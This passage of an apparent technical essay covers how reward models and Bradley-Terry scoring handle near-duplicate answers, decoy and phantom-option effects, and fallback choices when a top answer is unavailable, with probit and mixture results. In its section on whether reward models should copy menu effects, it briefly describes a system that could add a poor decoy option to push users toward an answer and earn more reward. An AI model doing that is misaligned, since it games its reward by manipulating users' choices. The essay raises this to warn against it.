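A leaderboard gives each model one score across all prompts, but a reward model scores each answer to a particular prompt. Variation between prompts can therefore cause failures in leaderboard scores that scores for individual prompts may avoid. For example, a model that is good at coding and poor at poetry gets a single leaderboard score, while a reward model can score its code high and its poem low.

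There is also reason to expect this problem in reward models, because their training comparisons often pair two answers that the same language model wrote to the same prompt. These answers may be much more alike than the typical answers of two related models. If votes between such similar answers are especially decisive, a reward model that also learns from less similar pairs will misjudge the size of some score gaps.

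Bakshi and colleagues looked for this in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries released by OpenAI researchers in 2020. They modeled each summary as having its own underlying quality, then compared votes on two summaries from the same system with votes on a human summary and a machine one. In the full dataset, same-system votes were 1.17 times as decisive as human-machine votes (interval 1.08 to 1.24). In the training split alone, the figure was 1.02 (interval 0.94 to 1.08).

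Other checks also failed to support the similarity explanation. Among pairs of machine summaries, votes became less decisive as the summaries became more similar, the opposite of the Arena pattern. The contrast with other machine-written pairs depended on a technical setting in the estimation. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether near-copies distort reward models this way.

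### Differences that annotators miss

Some near-copies are easy to tell apart, because the few differences stand out. Others are hard to tell apart because the important difference is easy to miss. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the second possibility. The log-odds of a vote are

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that a careful annotator would see, β is how much of it the annotator's attention picks up, and η is a bias towards one answer, for example because of its position or format. A vote can be close to even because the answers are about equally good or because annotators fail to see how they differ. Bradley-Terry treats the two cases alike.

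Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one has the decimal point in the wrong place. If most annotators overlook the error, the votes will be nearly even and the answers will get similar scores. When the top answer disappears, the system could easily pick the dangerous one. Collecting more votes of the same kind would be expensive. Xing shows that the number needed to identify the better answer grows at least in proportion to 1/β², where β measures the annotators' attention, so halving their attention roughly quadruples the minimum. A fact-checking tool or an instruction to compare the doses would probably help more.

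Bakshi and colleagues point out that, under this account, votes should be less decisive for pairs that are hard to tell apart, but votes between related models on Arena are more decisive. This is evidence against inattention as the main influence on those votes. Inattention could still explain some of the extra ties, since a voter who sees no difference may well call a tie. The Arena pattern also doesn't rule out hidden errors in particular answers. Two versions of a model may differ in tone, which users can see at a glance, or in a citation that nobody checks.

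Xing also examined 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models. In a one-score model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so the log-odds around any loop add up to zero. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes broke this rule, a small but statistically significant excess over the 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The test doesn't identify the cause, and Xing notes that combining different prompts and annotators could also produce this excess.

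Uneven attention can reverse a ranking in the same way as resemblance. In Xing's example, A is the best option and B the second-best, but annotators notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the differences between the other pairs. With one choice of numbers, A wins about 60% of its votes against each rival and B wins about 88% against C, so Bradley-Terry puts B first. Xing also proves that developers generally can't separate value from attention and bias using votes alone. They would need other evidence, such as a check on whether longer reviewing times change the result.

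### Making scores robust to clones

The number of near-copies can also affect scores. Voting theorists call interchangeable candidates clones, and in 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that adding a clone to an election shouldn't change the outcome. The Borda count fails this test. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard way of fitting a reward model fails it too.

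In their example, three groups of people with different tastes compare three answers, A, B and C. A wins 64% of its comparisons with B and 45% with C, while B wins 64% with C. Counting a comparison with itself as half a win, A's total is 1.59 and B's is 1.50, so A gets the higher score. Adding an exact copy of C raises A's total by 0.45 to 2.04 and B's by 0.64 to 2.14, which puts B ahead. If A and B were the candidates to replace a blocked answer, the choice between them could depend on how many paraphrases of C the developer happened to collect.

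Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Suppose the possible answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the dataset has one at 0.2 and another at 0.8, each with a weight of 0.5. If the developer adds a near-copy at 0.82, it gets a weight of 0.19 and the answer at 0.8 drops to 0.31, while the answer at 0.2 stays at 0.5. The fitting procedure multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both answers, so the near-copies together count for about as much as the original did.

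With these weights, adding a close enough copy of an answer changes every existing score by as little as the developer likes, and the copy's score is close to the original's. Likewise, if a developer drops an answer that still has a close enough copy in the data and refits the model, the other scores barely move. Both guarantees require the observed win rates to match the population's and every annotator to value nearby answers similarly. The second assumption can fail in practice because two answers may be almost identical as text but very different in value, as with the misplaced decimal point.

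The method also has practical drawbacks. The developer has to choose a measure of distance and define the space of possible answers, and the theory assumes enough votes on every pair, which reward-model datasets rarely have. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers so that each group has more comparisons, but the result may depend on how the developer forms the groups.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the standard reward model scored descriptions about romance highest on average, but after near-copies were added, it scored descriptions about art highest. The weighted model's averages stayed roughly the same. The problem can therefore arise with realistic text and only one comparison per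 answer, but the researchers designed the case to illustrate it and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

The weighting makes the ranking depend less on accidental repetition, but the scores still can't record that red-bus passengers would rather switch to the blue bus than take the train.

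## Decoys, compromises and options that are shown but unavailable

In the examples so far, a new option could only take people away from existing options. Under some conditions, though, a new option increases the share of the option it resembles, even when almost nobody chooses the new one. Removing an unpopular option could then change what many people choose.

### A beer that almost nobody picks

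Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100. Another cost $2.60 and was rated 70, so neither was better on both price and quality. Some students also saw a third beer that cost $1.80 and was rated 40. This beer is clearly worse than the first, which has a higher rating at the same price, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more.

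The third beer is a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others (the target). Adding a decoy tends to raise the target's share of choices at the expense of the other option (the competitor), which is called the decoy effect or attraction effect. Across six types of product, decoys raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points, although people chose the decoys themselves only about 2% of the time. Decoys like the third beer, which matched the target on its stronger attribute and were worse on its weaker one, added 13 points. A decoy that was worse only on the target's stronger attribute, such as a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50, added 4 points.

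The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the task without the decoys, and the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% with the decoys. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers.

These results violate a condition called regularity, which says that adding an option never raises the share of an option already on the menu. If S ⊆ T and x is in S, regularity requires

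P(x | S) ≥ P(x | T).

Every random utility model satisfies this condition, whatever distribution the rankings come from. Anyone who ranks x first on the larger menu also ranks it first on the smaller one, because the smaller menu adds no options. Removing other options can therefore increase but not reduce the share of people who choose x.

Decoys are therefore harder to model than similarity. Nested and mixed logits can handle the red and blue buses because that example only requires people's tastes for the two buses to be correlated. But these logits are random utility models, so no setting of their parameters can produce a decoy effect, which requires some people to change how they rank the target and the competitor when the menu changes.

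Diversion ratios also stop making sense. Suppose 55 out of 100 people choose the target, 43 the competitor and 2 the decoy, but without the decoy, 46 choose the target and 54 the competitor. Removing the decoy displaces only two people, yet the target loses nine and the competitor gains eleven. The diversion ratios calculated from these totals would be −450% for the target and 550% for the competitor.

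The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, is the tendency for people to choose an option more often when it is in the middle of a range. If a shop adds a beer at $3.40 with a rating of 90, the $2.60 beer becomes the middle option and tends to gain share relative to the cheapest one. Guney and Richter (2015), in *An Experiment on Aspiration-Based Choice*, put the average shift in Simonson's experiments at 17%. One explanation is that people find a middle option easier to justify.

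### Numbers, photographs and real purchases

The decoy effect appears in dozens of laboratory studies, but most describe every attribute with a number. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with options that people could taste, see or read about, and found no decoy effect in any of them. In one, adding watered-down grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and grape cut the share of people choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

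They then kept the options the same and changed only how they presented one attribute. The gambles differed in prize and chance of winning, and the televisions differed in price and picture quality.

| Options | How people saw the attribute | Target's share without a decoy | Target's share with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Probability as a number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles | Probability as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
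| Televisions | Quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |

Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with 4,033 web users. They again found the decoy effect with ratings, after an adjustment for people who seemed to be answering at random, but not the fall in the last row. In another version, people rated the photographs themselves before choosing, and the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. Asking people to estimate the probabilities on the wheels before choosing made no such difference, so it is unclear how much it matters whether people rate the options.

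Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect and got 11 reliable results. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, report that 24% of the 37 attempts that used only numbers succeeded, compared with 4% of the 54 that used pictures or verbal descriptions.

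Defenders of the effect replied that the critics had not met its conditions. Simonson told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) that the effect occurs only if people see one option as clearly better than another. Joel Huber and his co-authors, quoted by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), added that a decoy has little influence on people who already clearly prefer the target or the competitor. These conditions could explain many of the failures, but they also support much of the critics' practical point, because shoppers often have clear preferences and often fail to notice that one product dominates another.

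Sales data support the point that a decoy's effect depends on people noticing it. In *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, Wu and Cosguner studied a leading online diamond retailer, where one diamond can be both better and cheaper than another. They estimated that shoppers detected such pairs only 11% to 25% of the time, but that the better diamond's sales rose when they did. These estimates come from a statistical model of sales rather than a randomized experiment.

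Kato and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on a Japanese platform where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They encouraged a random group of artists to add a decoy plan, which cost more than an existing plan but offered the same rewards. For example, an artist with plans at 300 and 500 yen might add one at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. Sales rose significantly. This is good evidence that adding such plans increases income, but weaker evidence for the decoy effect. Fans use the platform to support artists, so some may have chosen the decoy plan to give more.

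### Losing an option after choosing it

*Decision Structuring with Phantom Alternatives* (Farquhar and Pratkanis, 1993) describes a phantom option as one that looks real but is unavailable when the person decides. Phantoms are the closest laboratory equivalent of a first choice that disappears, especially when people choose the option before learning that it is unavailable.

Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009), in *Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore?*, tested whether people's choices depend on when they learn that an option is unavailable. In one study, 109 students saw three beers. The first cost $6.00 and had a quality rating of 74, the second cost $6.50 and had the same rating, and the third cost $4.40 and had a rating of 63. Half the students learned at the start that the first beer was unavailable. The others chose from all three, then learned that the first was out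 of stock and chose again.

The second beer, which most resembles the missing one, got 45% of the choices in the first group and 64% in the second. In a pretest, 33 people had chosen between only the second and third beers, and 42% had picked the second. A developer relying on the pretest would have ranked the third beer higher, although the result was too close to an even split to establish the order.

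Fixed tastes could explain part of this pattern, because people who like the first beer probably care about quality and so rank the second beer above the third. Comparing the two groups shows how much fixed tastes can explain. When all three beers were available, 76% of students took the first, 4% the second and 20% the third. If everyone had a fixed ranking, the second beer's 45% share in the other group would consist of that 4% plus 54% of the students displaced from the first beer (0.04 + 0.76 × 0.54 = 0.45). In fact, 79% of the displaced students took the second beer.

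The same calculation works for their other studies in which the missing option was better than a similar one. The table shows the share of people who chose the similar option, then the share of displaced choosers who moved to it.

| Options | Missing option never choosable | Missing option choosable at first | Displaced choosers, if rankings were fixed | Displaced choosers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
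| Political candidates, first study | 19% | 39% | 26% | 54% |
| Five kinds of product | 34% | 50% | 47% | 59% |
| Political candidates, later study | 39% | 60% | 48% | 79% |
| Beer | 45% | 64% | 54% | 79% |

The groups were small, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference is in the same direction every time. Making an initial choice doesn't seem to be essential. In the later study of candidates, another group considered all three without choosing one, and 54% then took the similar candidate.

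Hedgcock and colleagues think that considering the missing option makes people care more about its strengths. Students who had been able to choose the first beer rated quality as more important than price in their final decision, while the others rated the two about equally. But they gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying their decision.

An inferior option can also make people more likely to choose a similar, better one, even after the inferior option disappears. When the missing beer was clearly worse than one of the other two, that better beer got 87% of choices if people had been able to choose the missing beer, and 68% if they had not. Almost nobody had wanted the missing beer, so people switching from it can't explain the difference.

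All these choices were hypothetical, and the students only imagined that a week passed before the option disappeared. The researchers also chose neutral reasons for the disappearance. Other reasons could affect how people judge similar options, since a product that sells out may look popular and a candidate who withdraws may look weak.

In Guney and Richter's main experiment, 99 students chose between bundles of real goods, such as pens and folders, knowing that they might receive what they chose. Each student chose from three bundles, which identified their favourite, from two of those bundles alone, and from the same two with the third displayed but marked unavailable. The choice between the two available bundles changed 16.4% of the time when the unavailable bundle was the student's favourite of the three, compared with 8.5% when it was not.

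Students also stated how much money they would need to swap their favourite for each of the other bundles, which gave each student's own measure of how close those bundles were to the favourite. When a choice changed, it moved to the closer bundle 77% of the time. Students picked the closer bundle 79% of the time when they saw only two bundles and 83% of the time when the unavailable favourite was also shown. The rise was significant only when the favourite was clearly better than both of the others.

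The similar option therefore gained only 4 points here, compared with 16 to 21 in the table above. The real rewards may have made students more careful. Guney and Richter also marked the favourite as unavailable from the start, whereas the larger effects appeared when people could at first choose the option they later lost. Knowing in advance that an option is unavailable seems to matter, and *The Impact of Phantom Decoys on Choices and Perceptions* argues that existing theories contradict each other because they have largely overlooked this.

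Closeness also depended partly on the person. In 36% of cases, the students' own measure disagreed with a simple count of how the items in the bundles differed. Their measure matched 83% of their choices, compared with 67% for the count. This comparison slightly favors the students' measure, because people ask for less money to accept a bundle they like more. Still, a developer who measures the similarity of answers by their wording could easily pick the wrong substitute for a particular user.

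### What annotation screens record

An advantage of pairwise voting is that an annotator comparing answers B and C has no third answer on the screen to act as a decoy. Other answers the annotator saw earlier for the same prompt could still influence the choice, since students in the beer study were affected by an option that was no longer available. Developers can reduce this risk by giving different pairs from one prompt to different annotators.

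Decoys are a greater risk when annotators see several answers on one screen. Suppose an annotator ranks B, C and a copy of B with an obvious mistake. If the flawed copy makes B look better, the annotator may rank B above C when they would otherwise have ranked C above B. If the developer then splits the ranking into pairs, the data will include a vote for B over C but no record that a decoy was present. Developers could check for this effect by recording everything shown on each screen and randomly varying which answers appear together.

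The experiments with photographs and drinks suggest that the effect will usually be weak for written answers, because people read them rather than compare two numbers. It could be stronger when an assistant recommends hotels, phone plans or other products with visible prices and ratings. Asking annotators to score every answer for accuracy and style before choosing might also strengthen it, as rating the television photographs did.

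A vote between the two remaining answers is good evidence of what a user will want if they never see A, for example because a safety filter silently blocks it. If the user chose A and then learned that it was unavailable, the vote may underestimate the appeal of the remaining answer most like A. The right forecast for the same two answers can therefore depend on what the user has already seen.

### Language models as choosers

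Developers also use language models to judge answers, and researchers use them as simulated consumers. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models on a benchmark of 140,000 choices between a standard product and a premium one. They varied the story around each purchase, such as whether it was a treat or routine. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the story suggested pleasure rather than practicality.

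People's choices shift in the same direction, but the models' choices seemed to shift through a different process. According to the theory behind the experiment, a story about pleasure should make a chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the model-story combinations showed both changes. Larger models were not reliably steadier, and writing out their reasoning sometimes made models more sensitive to the story.

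This experiment changed the description of the purchase without adding a third product, so it doesn't measure decoy effects. It does suggest caution about asking a language model to choose a fallback for a user. Telling the model that the first choice has sold out also changes the description, which could change the model's choice in ways that have little to do with what the user wants. The three-answer test with AI judges in the previous section was designed to detect the similarity effect, so it doesn't measure decoy effects either.

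Simulated users may also be too consistent. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the model's responses with that person's in 19 new studies. The average correlation between the two was only 0.20 across 164 outcomes. The personal data raised accuracy from 0.734 to 0.748, on a scale where random answers scored 0.629. Peng and colleagues identify five distortions, including "hyper-rationality". If simulated users are more rational than real ones, they could fail to show a decoy effect that real users would.

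A developer who relies on an AI judge can test it by having it choose between B and C, then adding a worse copy of B and repeating the choice with the answers in different positions. The result would apply to that judge, but finding out what people do when their first choice disappears would still require studying people.

### Scores that depend on the menu

To represent decoys, a model has to let an option's score change with the other options. The most general version is the universal logit, which keeps the exponential formula but replaces the fixed score r(i) with u(i, S), the score of option i on menu S:

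P(i | S) = exp(u(i, S)) / sum of exp(u(j, S)) over every j in S.

This formula can match any set of positive choice probabilities, because the developer can set u(i, S) to the logarithm of the probability that i is chosen from S. But without further restrictions, it predicts nothing about menus the developer hasn't tested.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, make the idea more useful by splitting the score into parts:

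u(i, S) = v(i) + sum of v(i; k) + sum of v(i; k, l) + …

The first term is option i's base score. The second adds an adjustment for each other option k on the menu, and the third adds one for each pair of other options, k and l. A decoy k has a positive v(i; k) for its target i, and a similar rival has a negative one. The compromise effect is a positive v(i; k, l) when i lies between the extremes k and l.

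In one result from Huber and colleagues, a car got 44% of choices against its competitor, and 66% when a decoy was also present. If nobody chose the decoy, the car's log-odds rose from ln(44/56) = −0.24 to ln(66/34) = 0.66. The model can reproduce this by adding 0.90 to the car's score, and nothing to its competitor's, only when the decoy is on the menu.

The number of adjustments grows quickly with the number of options. With 16 answers, each has a base score and 32,767 possible adjustments, one for every combination of the other 15. DeepHalo uses a neural network to calculate the adjustments from the options' features instead of estimating each one separately. Each layer averages information from the whole menu and combines it with the features of each option. One layer captures the influence of single rivals, a second adds the influence of pairs, and so on. The developer can therefore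 limit the complexity by choosing the number of layers.

The model as described here uses only the available options. After A disappears, it scores B and C as if A had never existed, so it can't reproduce the results for phantoms. Guney and Richter use a theory with two lists, one of everything the person sees and one of what they can choose. A menu-dependent reward model could also use both lists, calculating its adjustments from the first and its probabilities from the second. Training it would require data from people who had lost an option.

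### Should a reward model copy these effects?

A company forecasting how many users will pick each item on a displayed list should include menu effects if they improve predictions on new menus. Choosing what to recommend is different, because the presence of a worse copy of B is usually no evidence that B is more useful. Copying the decoy effect would also create a bad incentive. A system that chooses which options to display and is rewarded when users accept B could get more reward by adding a poor option that makes B look good.

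For recommendations, then, it seems better to include menu effects when fitting the model and remove them when ranking the options. The developer can't simply rank by base scores, because in this formula the base score is an option's score when it is alone on the menu, and a person with only one option always chooses it, whatever its score. Instead, the developer has to pick a reference menu. If two answers remain, the natural choice is a menu of just those two. For a longer list, the developer could average each answer's score over many randomly chosen menus, so that no single decoy has much influence.

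Some menu effects should stay because they carry information, as the frogs' legs did for the restaurant customer. The hardest case is a user who has just lost a first choice and now leans towards a similar option. Considering the lost option may have given them a passing bias or helped them work out what they care about. The beer drinkers found their final choice easier to justify after losing their first one (an average of 9.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.9), but that doesn't show they would have enjoyed the beer more. If only two good options remain, an assistant can show the user both and explain how each differs from the one they lost.

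## What pairwise answers leave undetermined

Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking, unaffected by decoys or removed options, and votes by it. Even then, unlimited pairwise votes may not show which options people would choose if they lost their first choice. The two populations below illustrate the problem.

| Ranking | Spread population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | 0 |
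| B, A, C | 1/6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Every pair of options gets a 50–50 vote in both populations. When A disappears, the people who had chosen it divide evenly between B and C in the spread population, but all move to B in the split population. Bradley-Terry gives the three options equal scores in both populations, so it predicts an even division for each. It also fits both sets of votes perfectly, so a developer could not detect the wrong prediction by checking the fit.

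If half the people instead rank A, C, B and the other half rank B, C, A, every pair still ties, but everyone whose first choice was A moves to C when A disappears. Mixing these populations can produce any split of A's supporters between B and C without changing any pairwise result.

### What the votes do settle

Pairwise votes do show how the whole population would divide between any two remaining options. If A disappears from a menu of A, B and C and everyone needs a replacement, the developer only needs the votes between B and C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats the preference probabilities for each pair of answers to a prompt as the basic information in pairwise data, and proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them in KL divergence. That model can still be wrong about a particular pair, as the Borda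 result showed, so the votes are the better guide when there are enough of them.

If three options remain, pairwise answers can leave even the whole population's choices uncertain. Suppose everyone's favourite is a fourth option, D, and their rankings of A, B and C follow one of the two patterns in the table. When D disappears, a third of the spread population would choose B, but nobody in the split population would.

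Lopsided votes narrow the possibilities. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 55% prefer B to C. The 60% who prefer A to B and the 55% who prefer B to C must overlap by at least 15 points, so at least 15% of people have the ranking A, B, C. By the same reasoning, at least 5% have the ranking A, C, B. At most 60% can rank A first, so if A disappears, between 25% (15 of 60) and 92% (55 of 60) of the people who rank it first would move to B. The Bradley-Terry model predicts about 53%.

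Pairwise votes sometimes determine people's full rankings exactly. In the earlier example where everyone preferred A to C, the same calculation shows that at least 20% of people rank the options A, B, C and at least 45% rank them A, C, B. These minimums add up to 65%, the most who could rank A first, so an analyst could recover the displaced choosers' preferences from those votes.

### Correlated tastes

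The same problem arises in a standard statistical model, the correlated probit, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study. It extends Thurstone's model by letting a person's utilities for different options be correlated. Across the population, the utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution with averages μ and covariances Σ. A positive covariance between two options means that people who like one more than average also tend to like the other more than average. The share of people who prefer option i to option j is

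P(i beats j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / s_ij), where s_ij² = Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s_ij is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities.

If the averages are equal, every pair ties whatever the covariances are. Suppose A, B and C have equal averages and variances, and tastes for C are independent of tastes for the other two. If the correlation between A and B is 0.75, 72% of the people whose first choice is A move to B when A disappears. If the correlation is −0.75, only 37% do.

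Besides ties, another problem is that different averages and covariances can give exactly the same pairwise probabilities. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that every correlated probit model with three or more options has infinitely many such alternatives, even excluding trivial changes such as adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities or doubling every utility. This happens because each pairwise probability depends only on the ratio of the average utility gap to the gap's standard deviation, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. The table shows two such settings of the averages and covariances, which no number of pairwise votes could distinguish.

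| | Similar tastes for A and B | Similar tastes for B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A's average lead over B (standard deviation) | 0.3 (0.6) | 0.7 (1.4) |
| B's average lead over C (standard deviation) | 0.7 (1.4) | 0.3 (0.6) |
| A's average lead over C (standard deviation) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Votes for A over B | 69% | 69% |
| Votes for B over C | 69% | 69% |
| Votes for A over C | 84% | 84% |
| People who choose A from all three | 55% | 69% |
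| A's choosers who move to B | 72% | 57% |

### Why a choice among three helps

Now suppose the developer asks another group of people to pick the best of all three options. Anyone who prefers B to C either picks B from the three or has the ranking A, B, C. It follows that

share ranking A, B, C = share preferring B to C − share picking B from all three.

This gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the spread population and 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in the split one. The developer can ask different people the two questions and doesn't need to know who they are. This step also works without assuming a normal distribution.

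Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use this subtraction to find the share of people with each ranking of three options. They prove that those shares determine the probit model's averages and covariances, apart from the trivial changes.

The proof represents each person's tastes for three options as a point on a plane, which is possible because only differences between utilities affect choices. Three lines through the origin mark where A ties with B, B with C, and A with C. These lines divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking, and the population has a bell-shaped distribution over the plane.

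Pairwise votes show how much of the cloud lies on each side of each line, and therefore how far its middle is from the line relative to its width, but not whether the cloud is round or stretched. Its shape can be worked out from the share of people between two lines. Rescaling the plane until the cloud is round changes the angles between the lines. With the distances from the cloud's middle to the lines fixed, the share of people between two lines rises steadily with the angle between them, so only one angle matches the observed share. The angles then show how stretched the original cloud was, which gives the covariances.

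With more than three options, the same method works for each set of three, but each set has its own scale. The sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} both include the gap between A and B, so an analyst can use that gap to put both sets on the same scale and then link other sets the same way.

The argument uses both pairwise votes and best-of-three choices. If there are only three options in total, best-of-three choices alone would not determine the model.

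### How many answers this takes

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also show how to estimate the averages and covariances when people rank three options in full. The number of rankings needed to estimate all of them to within ε grows roughly as n²/ε², where n is the number of options. Doubling the number of options or halving the permitted error therefore requires about four times as many rankings.

They prove that no method can improve much on this growth rate, because every pair of options has to appear together in enough questions. If a prompt has 16 answers and the scale is set so that the variances average 1, each pair must appear together in about 300 questions to give a 95% chance of estimating every covariance to within 0.0125. There are 120 pairs, and each question covers three, so the developer needs about 12,000 questions for that one prompt.

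Their proof guarantees only that a far larger number of answers is enough. That number depends on γ, the share of people who hold the rarest ranking of any three options, and grows as 1/γ²⁴, so halving γ multiplies it by about 17 million. A better proof might remove most of this dependence, but for now the guarantee is little help in estimating how many answers a developer would need in practice.

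A reward-model dataset with one vote per pair falls far short of even the lower figure, so the model would have to learn correlations from the features of the answers.

### Simulated choices, films and sushi

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested each model on six options that a user had ranked or rated. They gave the model the user's order for four of them and had it predict which of the other two the user preferred. The table shows the median accuracy for several simulated populations.

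| Simulated population | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages, no correlation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal averages, covariances of ±1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal averages, random covariances | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Different averages, covariances of ±1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Different averages, random covariances | 63% | 68% | 71% |

With equal averages and covariances of ±1, training on best-of-three choices instead of pairs raises accuracy from chance to 79%. But when the averages differ too, the probit trained on pairs is just as accurate as the one trained on best-of-three choices. The size of each majority then depends partly on the correlations, so pairwise votes contain some information about them but don't fully determine them. However, the probit trained on pairs also estimated correlations in data that had none, and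 its estimates could depend on its starting values.

The benefit mostly disappeared on real data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used ratings of jokes and films and rankings of sushi, in 16 combinations of dataset and input features. The best-of-three probit had the same median accuracy as the logit in 14 of them, to the nearest percentage point. It was one point worse in one and two points better in the other, where it scored 68% on sushi rankings. That was the only dataset in which every person had judged every option. They call the improvement over the logit modest and note that differences in average popularity were strong in these datasets.

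The probit trained on pairs did worse than the logit in all 16 cases. A developer who has only pairwise votes may therefore be better off with the simpler logit, despite its unrealistic assumption about fallbacks.

The best-of-three model learned plausible correlations between Netflix users' tastes for different films, such as 0.57 for the two *Kill Bill* films and −0.41 for *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. These correlations are useful for choosing a fallback. If someone wants the first *Kill Bill* film and it is unavailable, the second is probably a better suggestion than a more popular film with a different audience.

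Correlations also affect which options are worth offering together. The researchers used each model to design a sushi menu of a fixed size that would give the highest average utility when each person takes their favourite item on it. For a menu of two, the logit chose fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, while the best-of-three probit chose sea urchin and one kind of tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion, and people who like it tend to be less keen on tuna, so a menu with both suits more people. With menus of two or three items, people in the test data were more likely to find their favourite sushi on the best-of-three model's menu.

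A menu that suits many people may not offer the best substitutes when an item sells out. If the fatty tuna is gone, people who wanted it may be happier with ordinary tuna than with sea urchin.

### Hidden types of annotator

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a similar result for annotators who differ in ways the developer hasn't recorded. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as relevance and style, and each annotator by a list of weights, β. An annotator's score for an answer is the weighted sum of its features, and choices follow the logit model.

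Suppose half the annotators have weights β and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, −β. If the first half score one answer higher than another by z, the second half score it lower by z. The overall vote is then

½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Every pair ties, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

Asking annotators to choose among three options can reveal the disagreement. Suppose half the annotators give A, B and C strengths of 4, 1 and 1/4, and the other half give them strengths of 1/4, 1 and 4. A and C then get about 40% of the choices each and B gets 19%, whereas each would get a third if all annotators were indifferent. When A disappears, 76% of the people who chose it move to B, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 50%.

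With enough people, one best-of-three choice from each can determine the whole distribution of weights. Chidambaram and colleagues take this theorem from a 2012 article by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. It has several conditions besides menus of at least three:

- The answers' features must vary enough to separate the different tastes.
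- Annotators' tastes must be unrelated to the prompts and answers they see.
- Extreme tastes must be rare enough.

The second condition could fail if annotators write their own prompts. Programmers, for instance, may ask different questions from other people and want a different style of answer. The theorem also assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than a neural reward model.

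Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person chose only once, picking whichever of two or three phrases best matched their personality. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to try to identify the personality types and train a language model for each.

| Training data | First opposite type | Second opposite type | Third type |
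|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Large dataset with known types | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choosing among three options improved accuracy for the opposite types, as the theory predicts, but slightly reduced it for the third type. Even with three options, accuracy was much lower than with known types and plenty of data.

### What could replace choices among three

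If each person has a fixed ranking, linking two pairwise votes from the same person can be enough to identify fallback choices. The developer would ask one random group to compare A with B, then B with C. Anyone who picks A and then B has the ranking A, B, C. A second random group would compare A with C, then C with B, and anyone who picks A and then C has the ranking A, C, B. Comparing the share of the first group that ranks A, B, C with the share of the second that ranks A, C, B shows how people who prefer A would divide between B and C if A disappeared.

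In the split population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but in the spread population only a third of them do. Asking each person both comparisons would reveal this difference without showing anyone three answers at once, which reduces the risk of decoy effects. Careless votes would distort the result, though, because someone who picks A and then B by mistake looks the same as someone who holds that ranking.

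Learning a person's tastes in full takes many more votes. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the weights a person gives to features can be worked out from pairwise choices if the comparisons are varied enough. This requires at least as many comparisons as weights, as well as the probability of each choice, which a single vote doesn't reveal. A reward model with thousands of features would need more data than any annotator could provide.

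A few broad types of people may be easier to find. In another simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls to create people from four countries and gave each person 32 questions. Their algorithm was 71% to 77% accurate across the countries, compared with 70% to 78% when the developer knew each person's country. But a single model for everyone was 68% to 75% accurate, so there was little to gain from separating the types.

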